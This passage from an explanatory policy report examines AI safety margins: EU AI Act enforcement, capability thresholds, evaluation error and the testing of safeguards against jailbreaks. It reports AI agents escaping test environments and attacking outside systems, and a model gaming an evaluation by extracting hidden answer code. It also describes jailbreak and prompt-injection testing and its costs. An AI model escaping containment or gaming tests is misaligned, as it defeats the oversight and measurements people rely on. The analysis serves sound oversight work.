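| California SB 53 | yes | a process, and the harms it must address |
| New York RAISE Act | yes, from January 2027 | much the same as California |
| Paris Call | no | general promises about testing and warnings |

These are all process rules, in the sense used earlier for scaffolds and pipelines. The closest to a performance rule is the Code's ban on proceeding with an unacceptable risk, but the provider decides what is acceptable.

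### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission may also test models itself. The procedure for these tests came into force on 10 August, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

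The Office began by asking questions, and published accounts give two dates for its first formal requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date must be right, or very nearly so, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, was also in a position to know when they arrived. The later date was a Saturday and probably comes from a LinkedIn post that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that weekend. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes the post.

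More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice and how they monitor a model after release. These are sensible questions about process, but none of these accounts mentions a question about the size of anyone's safety margin.

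The Commission sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. In the summer, AI agents from both companies had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

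Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports an October approach about the incidents, so there may have been earlier contact. Its unnamed sources expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

These cases may depend on whether the rules cover this kind of failure at all. The agents escaped during testing, so a wider margin on released models would not have stopped them. The Act contains exemptions for research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether it covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code is clearer, since its signatories recognise that they should assess risks during development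 as well as after release. If the Act does not apply, its adversarial testing requirement will have the same gap as the building rules before Ronan Point, which did not address the loss of a wall.

### Relying on the provider's word

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had still learned of some from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for computing power and test results.

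The complaint is fair, but the AI Office does have some evidence to check. Under the Code, a provider's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office has the right to ask for more. Suppose a provider ran 10% of the tasks in an evaluation so badly that the model couldn't show what it could do. Five samples would include at least one of the bad runs 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and 50 samples would include one over 99% of the time, though a reviewer would still have to recognise it as bad.

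This takes staff, and the Office has more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs wanted 100 in that unit, according to their statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office.

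Outside evaluators can help, but their independence varies. Ziosi and colleagues describe studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Japan's nuclear regulator similarly relied on plant operators when it considered station blackout. The AI Office has also set up a channel for whistleblowers such as the one at Hamaoka.

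### A proposal for common numbers

Anterola and colleagues propose the same minimum threshold for every company and a shared way to measure it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. One of the organisations behind the proposal, the French centre CeSIA, also signed the open letter, so it has a stake in tighter enforcement.

The proposal is most concrete for cyberattacks. Its lowest threshold uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. If a model completes the whole attack even occasionally, using at most 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), its developer must strengthen the safeguards. No model had done this before 2026, but two released that April did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

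These results had different consequences under the two companies' rules. GPT-5.5 crossed a cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework, which led to extra safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the test but crossed no formal threshold, because Anthropic's framework had none for cyberattacks. A threshold shared by the two companies would have applied to both models.

The result of a shared test still depends on how many attempts testers make. Anterola and colleagues want to avoid a result that depends on a single lucky run, so their threshold applies only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the kind of interval they chose, one success puts the lower end above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The proposal has testers fix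 the number of attempts in advance, and a regulator would have to make sure it isn't too low.

The paper also contains something close to a required safety factor. Using a model of cybercrime, it estimates that unrestricted public access to a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm. To bring this below $1 billion, the figure in the American laws, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access by a factor of 68, to about 1.5% of what the public would otherwise have.

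The estimated factor of 68 is not reliable enough to write into a law. It is proportional to the total cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and that uncertainty alone means the factor could be as low as 14 or as high as 136. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs by judgement, and call the results illustrative. They also compare a yearly total with a legal figure that applies to a single incident. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what an auditor would have to measure, such as how often the wrong people pass an identity check or get around the monitoring.

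For biological weapons, they found that no defensible threshold is possible yet. Existing tests are too easy for current models, cover only part of the path to a weapon, or belong to one company and can't be repeated by others. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching for a model that clearly breaks the past trend in AI progress.

### Judgement or numbers

Supporters of flexible rules can argue from the biology result that if specialists who set out to find a number could not defend one, a legislature probably could not either. Ziosi and colleagues add that a score can seem more precise than it is, and that some dangers, such as loss of control, have no relevant history from which to estimate a probability.

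Numerical thresholds for AI can also become outdated quickly. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a handful of models exceeded that threshold when the Act passed, but hundreds could within a few years. The chairs had drafted the Code for about 5 to 15 companies. A fixed margin could become outdated in the same way. Developers might also train their models to do well on whatever test the margin used, as carmakers strengthened the side of the car that IIHS tested.

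The argument for numbers is that without them nobody can see a margin shrink. Many developers now judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available, including rivals' models. If the standard lets each new release add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰) even though each one complies. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this kind of gradual rise. Competition makes it worse, because a company with a wide margin loses time and customers to one with a narrow margin, and outsiders can't tell which company has the wider margin.

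The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 shows that a number can be useful even if it wasn't precisely derived, but a record of safe flight supports that number, and frontier AI has no comparable record. A required margin set today would be a guess for most risks, and for biological risks it could give false comfort.

Requiring providers to state their margins in a common unit would be easier to defend. Regulators could specify the test, the computing budget and the number of attempts. Every provider would then report how far its model falls below the tier and how much of that distance it reserves for each of the three uncertainties. For cyberattacks, where a suitable test exists, regulators could also set a minimum margin. Signatories to the Code already have to send the AI Office details of their margins under Measure 7.2, so the Office could start by asking every signatory to report them in the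 same form.

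## Estimating how far an AI model lies below a danger threshold

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code calls for a margin below a risk tier, so a provider has to estimate how far below the tier its model lies. A developer who announces that a new model is "below the threshold" is comparing an estimate with a limit. Reaching that conclusion takes four steps, and each can go wrong.

| Step | Main choices | How a mistake shows |
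|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks that stand for the danger | written questions, one hard step, or a simulation of the whole threat | the model does well on the test, but people who use it do no better in practice, or the reverse |
| Elicit the model's best performance | tools, computing budget, number of attempts | someone later gets a much higher score from the same model |
| Compare with a cut-off | a score, an older model's result, or expert judgement | nobody can name a result that would have counted as crossing |
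| Allow for error and growth | number of tasks, size of the buffer, date of the next test | a model turns out to be over the threshold before the next test |

Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60 out of 100 and a model solves 84 of 200 tasks, for a score of 42. It seems to lie 18 points below the threshold. The standard error of its score is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200), or 3.5 points. A cautious tester adds 1.65 standard errors, about 6 points, to the score, just as seismic engineers subtract 1.65 standard deviations from a tank's capacity. If better tools could raise the model's score by another 8 points, only 4 of the 18 points are left to cover growth before the next test.

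### Tasks that stand for the danger

The cheapest approach is to show that a new model scores lower than an older one that has proved safe. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice at the leading developers, notes that this works only while the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Testers can instead check whether the model removes a bottleneck, such as a lack of laboratory skill, but this depends on experts having identified the right bottleneck. The most direct and expensive approach is to simulate a large part of the threat with real people.

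*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

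Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). However, the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so even if AI had truly doubled the completion rate, the trial would have had less than an even chance of detecting it. The models tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones may help more.

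Models of that generation already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have judged them much closer to the danger threshold than one who relied on the laboratory results. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### The elicitation gap

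The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers get from a model and the highest score anyone could get from it. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the highest possible score, but each better elicitation method reveals part of it.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Changing the setup raised the score by almost 30 points. If the danger threshold had been 80%, testers who used only the standard setup would have reported that the model was comfortably below it.

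According to R&D World, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a benchmark by itself and 91.9 when it could divide the work among several subagents. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 88.0. Using subagents therefore added 3.1 points, almost four times the 0.8-point gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. A change in how a model is used can move it closer to a danger threshold after its release, without further training.

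Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing models with suitable tools and computing power, and accepts that others may put much more effort into elicitation. A test may underestimate a model's ability if the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If a model scores 40 with one million tokens and 50 with ten million, the testers have not found its limit. Refusals can also lower a score without showing that the model lacks the ability. Models may also behave differently when they are tested, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models more often voiced suspicion of being evaluated than its other recent models did.

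### A model that cheated

A score can also be too high. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts.

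| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | outside the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its usual rule makes sense for measuring honest software work but could understate some dangers, because finding a hidden flaw in a test environment is a hacking skill.

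METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on the assumption that Sol lies near the trend, which a capability test is supposed to check. OpenAI also reviewed and approved METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

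### A threshold without a number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. The policy sets no test score for either threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached them.

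Anthropic has judged three successive models to be below CB-2. In June 2026 it called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and in September it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November release of Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and of Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

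*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes some of the evidence from Anthropic's own assessment. Teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and experts graded their reports. No report for any model so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders also estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

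The feasibility grade suggests a wide distance from the threshold, but the time saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the other. An outsider can't tell which matters more, because Anthropic has not published what result on either measure would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic also changed the threshold when it revised the wording in May 2026, so a model below it in April and one below it in November may not have met the same standard.

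Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2. He expects, however, that some later model will bring a sudden jump once someone finds a way around the failures that now hold these models back, and he doubts that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of them necessary, and the model succeeds at each with the same probability:

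| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model's ability at each step of a project can improve steadily while success at the whole project goes from nearly impossible to likely, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances across the stages of a cyberattack in the same way. This is a cliff edge, like the one at the top of a flood barrier, and testers who grade only finished projects get little warning of it. They would see the improvement earlier if they measured each step separately.

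When a threshold is numerical, outsiders can at least dispute a company's judgement that its model is below it. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as dangerously automated if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. Anthropic judged that its use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its rate of progress. Mowshowitz objects that an estimate for a somewhat stronger internal model put the speedup at a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 versions of the calculation reached 2 or more. That estimate is only 6% below the limit and its interval extends above it, so it can't show that the model is safely under the limit.

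The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in an updated filing for investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The words "or expect" gave the rule a buffer by making it apply before anyone had observed the doubling.

### Buffers in company frameworks

Google DeepMind describes its buffer most explicitly. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk, and sets "alert thresholds" meant to signal that a model might reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear at lower capability. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions only if they have changed enough to cast doubt on the earlier conclusion. If progress speeds up, it may test more often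 or adjust the alert thresholds.

The company may also adjust an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the company originally set the threshold too low. But the framework doesn't specify how large the buffer should be, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an adjustment was justified or made for convenience.

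Anthropic's lower biology threshold serves as an early warning for the higher one. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only by its own staff poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Because the 30 days start at that determination, a company that is slow to make it can delay the analysis without missing the deadline.

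OpenAI's framework also has two levels. In the April 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues quote, a model is "High" for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model's reaching High is therefore a warning of Critical, but the levels are separated by descriptions of capability, and nobody can convert that gap into months. That version ties testing to new models and significant changes, not to fixed dates.

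The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, required new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing used in training with gains in efficiency. The 2025 version still allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

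An interval measured in compute gets shorter in calendar time when progress speeds up. In an example from the current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months. If the pace of progress doubled, as in the threshold for AI research, the same increase would take less than four months. But compute does not capture gains from better tools, such as the 30-point gain on ARC-AGI-3, so the three-month rule was useful too.

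### How long a distance lasts

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. About eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The best score rose by almost 9 points a month on average, but this average is misleading because scores usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top.

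Odds describe such a curve better. A score of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 70.3% means odds of about 2.4 to 1, which is 234 times higher. The odds therefore doubled almost eight times in eight months, or about once a month. They may have grown faster than that, since the starting score was below 1%.

If a dangerous tier lies at 60 on a test that moves this fast, the model crosses it at odds of 1.5 to 1. Working backwards one doubling at a time gives the highest score at which a developer could safely wait for the next test:

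| Time until the next test | Highest safe score today |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 43 |
| 3 months | 16 |
| 6 months | 2 |

These scores include no allowance for error or elicitation. The model in the first example has 4 points left after both allowances, so it would reach the cut-off in about a week. With six months between tests, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards almost as soon as the model could do any of the tasks.

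In practice, testing at each release shortens the interval between tests. Anthropic's three Mythos releases between June and November were two or three months apart. But a new model can bring several months of progress at once, so the developer has to test it before anyone, including its own staff, uses it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 probably rise unusually fast, because public benchmarks attract effort and developers can train for the skills they reward. The scores also don't measure danger. A model that solves unfamiliar games may be no better at guiding a novice through laboratory work, and an attacker also needs materials, money and a way past the safeguards. Risk need not rise in proportion to the score either, since a gain from 55 to 60 may remove the last obstacle to an attack even if the gain from 10 to 20 changed nothing outside the test.

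The benchmark does show that a gap that looks enormous can close within two of Anthropic's longest reporting periods. To decide how often to retest for a particular danger, a developer needs to repeat the calculation using tests of that danger, with each new model and the best tools then available. For hacking, the simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues propose could supply the scores. For biology, a trial like Hong's takes eight weeks in the laboratory alone, and at the pace of progress on ARC-AGI-3, scores would rise from 30 to over 60 in that time.

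## Testing AI safeguards against attackers

Once a model can do something dangerous, its safety depends on the safeguards that stop people from misusing that ability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should test a model both without its safeguards, to learn what it can do, and with them, to learn what attackers could get from it. Testing with the safeguards on has no close parallel in structural engineering because attackers, unlike wind and earthquakes, look for the weakest point and learn from failed attempts.

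Suppose nine of a building's ten doors each stop 99% of intruders and the tenth stops only half. An intruder who picks a door at random gets in about 6% of the time, while one who has found the weak door gets in 50% of the time. Strengthening the other nine doors would not lower the second intruder's chances.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design-basis threat defines the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The public version includes a well-trained armed team with help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret. Plants do not have to defend against attacks by a foreign state, which the rules leave to the government.

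The NRC checks the guards with force-on-force exercises. A mock attack team tries to reach and disable a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core. Between 1991 and 2001, these exercises exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested.

Critics concluded that many plants were easy targets. The industry replied that the mock attackers knew more about a plant's defences than real ones would, and that plants corrected the weaknesses. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, and that the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and used unrealistic weapons. These conditions favoured the defenders, so a plant that lost would probably also have lost on an ordinary night, but a plant that won might have lost without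 the extra guards.

After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC strengthened the design-basis threat and made the exercises more realistic and more frequent. Since then, its annual reports have typically listed no more than a few losses a year among 20 or so plants. The guards have probably improved, but the exercises changed too, so comparing the two failure rates doesn't show by how much.

The dispute continued over who designed the test. In 2004 the industry hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, even though it also guarded about half the plants. In 2006 the GAO reported that the NRC, after hearing from the industry, had removed some weapons from its draft description of the attack that plants must be prepared to repel. This made it seem that the NRC had considered what plants could feasibly resist, and not only what weapons terrorists might use.

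Even a fair exercise gives limited evidence. If mock attackers beat a plant's guards 20% of the time, the guards would still win three exercises in a row 51% of the time (0.8³).

### How much a clean result proves

Testers can attack an AI model far more often than a nuclear plant. Suppose they make n attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has a chance p of success, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value left is

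p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if 300 attempts to break a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

To keep the chance of any break in 1,000 attempts under 5%, the success rate per attempt must be no more than about 5 in 100,000. Testers would need about 58,000 trials without a break to show this with 95% confidence. They would need about 4,300 even to show that the chance is under 50%.

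| Attempts by attackers | Highest success rate that keeps the chance of a break under 5% | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 in 1,000 | about 580 |
| 1,000 | 5 in 100,000 | about 58,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 in 10 million | about 5.8 million |

Testers therefore need about 58 trials without a failure for every attempt they expect attackers to make. This quickly becomes impractical for a service open to the public.

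### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but many attacks are variations on one idea, and if the idea fails, the variations will probably fail too. If 300 attempts contain only 30 different ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent attempts. In that case, if no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is almost 10%, not 1%.

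Attackers also differ in skill and persistence. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the American AI security company Gray Swan, includes results from contests in which members of the public try to break models. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had made the average of about 1,260 attempts, each with a 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, did. Many of the others probably gave up early, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. So even if a developer hires ten testers and none of them breaks the model, more skilled or persistent testers might.

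Safeguards can also change between attempts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how models handle biology requests and reports that scores changed from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers modify their safeguards over time. A thousand attempts spread over a month may therefore test several systems, and developers may have replaced all of them by the time the results come out.

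### What it cost to break four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, compared the safeguards of four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of 1,500 attacks built mostly from publicly known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

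To save money, the team tested attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team tried attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least three-quarters of them. An attacker could reuse such an attack for most requests in that domain.

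| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The difference between the random and expert attacks shows why it is a mistake to treat an attacker as a random hazard. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

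The costs of $58 and $278 are averages, which the team calculated by dividing its total spending on a model by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

The researchers adjusted the number of attacks for near-duplicates. An attacker is less likely to find one of ten jailbreaks that share an idea than one of ten unrelated jailbreaks, because missing the idea means missing all ten. With this adjustment, finding the first jailbreak would cost an estimated $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain, amounts an ordinary person could afford. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states in its headline that both models "broke for under $300", which is true of the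 averages but not of these estimates for Gemini.

The figure of $14,000 for the other two models comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,500 attacks works, testers can be 95% confident that no more than about one in 500 would work, so an attacker drawing from the same pool must expect to try at least 500. At $1 per attack, the lower limit on the attacker's expected cost is $500. If the testers had run 15,000 attacks and none had worked, the limit would have been $5,000 for the same model. Better data likewise raised the water tank's HCLPF without making the tank stronger.

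Timm and colleagues list the same lower limit, $14,200, for biological weapons on Grok and Gemini, where they also found no universal jailbreak. That result is less reliable than it looks because human checks found that the team's automated grader had missed a third of the successful biology answers. With that miss rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

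The grader can't be the whole explanation, because the same test found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier version of Grok. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model began to answer. Their safeguards are probably stronger in biology than in other areas, but the test can't show how much stronger.

The team measured resistance to a fixed list of attacks. It left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which are often more powerful but more complex and expensive to run. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a clean result in the team's test, to help with cyberattacks.

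### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published its attack list and methods as part of a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent known or easily discovered versions of these attacks from reliably obtaining practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard relies on defences that other developers already use and have described publicly, so a company that fails can't argue that compliance is impossible.

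Timm and colleagues say a model that fails to comply lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that complies isn't necessarily secure. Even an attack that works on 70% of dangerous requests doesn't count as a universal jailbreak under the leaderboard's definition.

The standard is calibrated to current practice, as American building codes were in 1979. A record of rare failure justified this for buildings, but AI safeguards have no such record, so even the best defences in the industry could be too weak. The standard also has to change faster than a building code because attackers develop new techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise it as attacks, defences and models' capabilities develop.

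Because the list of attacks is public, developers can prepare for it as carmakers prepared for crash tests. That would fix real vulnerabilities, but only those that the listed attacks exploit.

### A success rate needs a number of attempts

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them. For chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had rates of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones.

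Rates this low look safe until someone tries repeatedly. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts is

- **chemical:** 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%
- **biological:** 1 − 0.971⁵⁰, or about 77%

The true figures could be lower if the safeguards fail on a few requests and hold on all the others, because 50 attempts at one request would then usually achieve no more than the first few. If every repeat had the same result as the first attempt, the chance for chemical weapons would stay at 1.4%. The chance could be higher than 51% if the attacker learns from each failure. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so the chance over 50 attempts is probably well above the rate for one.

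Readers can easily be misled by comparing attack success rates that measure different things. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, had a rate of 2.3% per attempt for chemical weapons. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also had a rate of 2.3%, but for up to 15 attacks, in a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. At 2.3% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 29% of the time.

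Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. It also runs private evaluations for AI labs, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia. These relationships could create pressure to publish flattering results, much as Wackenhut's two roles did in nuclear security. The results so far don't suggest this, since an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, did worst in the prompt injection test, where attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time.

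### How serious one break is

A count of jailbreaks gives no indication of how much harm each could cause. Timm and colleagues checked that harmful answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors, each of which receives a score from 0 to 3:

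- **Capability gain:** what the jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't
- **Capability scope:** how many kinds of attack it helps with
- **Ease of deployment:** how easily someone can use it
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily others can find it

The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how high or low the overall rating can be, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

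The scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a rating can fall without any change in the model. Anthropic's example, from an earlier draft scale, is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before that would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

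This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor measure of safety margin. If a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less from jailbreaking a well-protected one, so the rating of any jailbreak of the protected model can fall. The public is no safer, since attackers can now get the same help from the rival's model.

### Attacker effort as a margin

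Calculating a safety margin requires measuring demand and capacity in the same unit. For safeguards, the demand could be the resources of the most capable attacker they are supposed to stop, and the capacity could be the minimum resources needed to defeat them. If a rule required safeguards to stop an attacker with $2,000, and the cheapest successful attack cost $10,000, the safety factor would be 5 and the margin would be $8,000.

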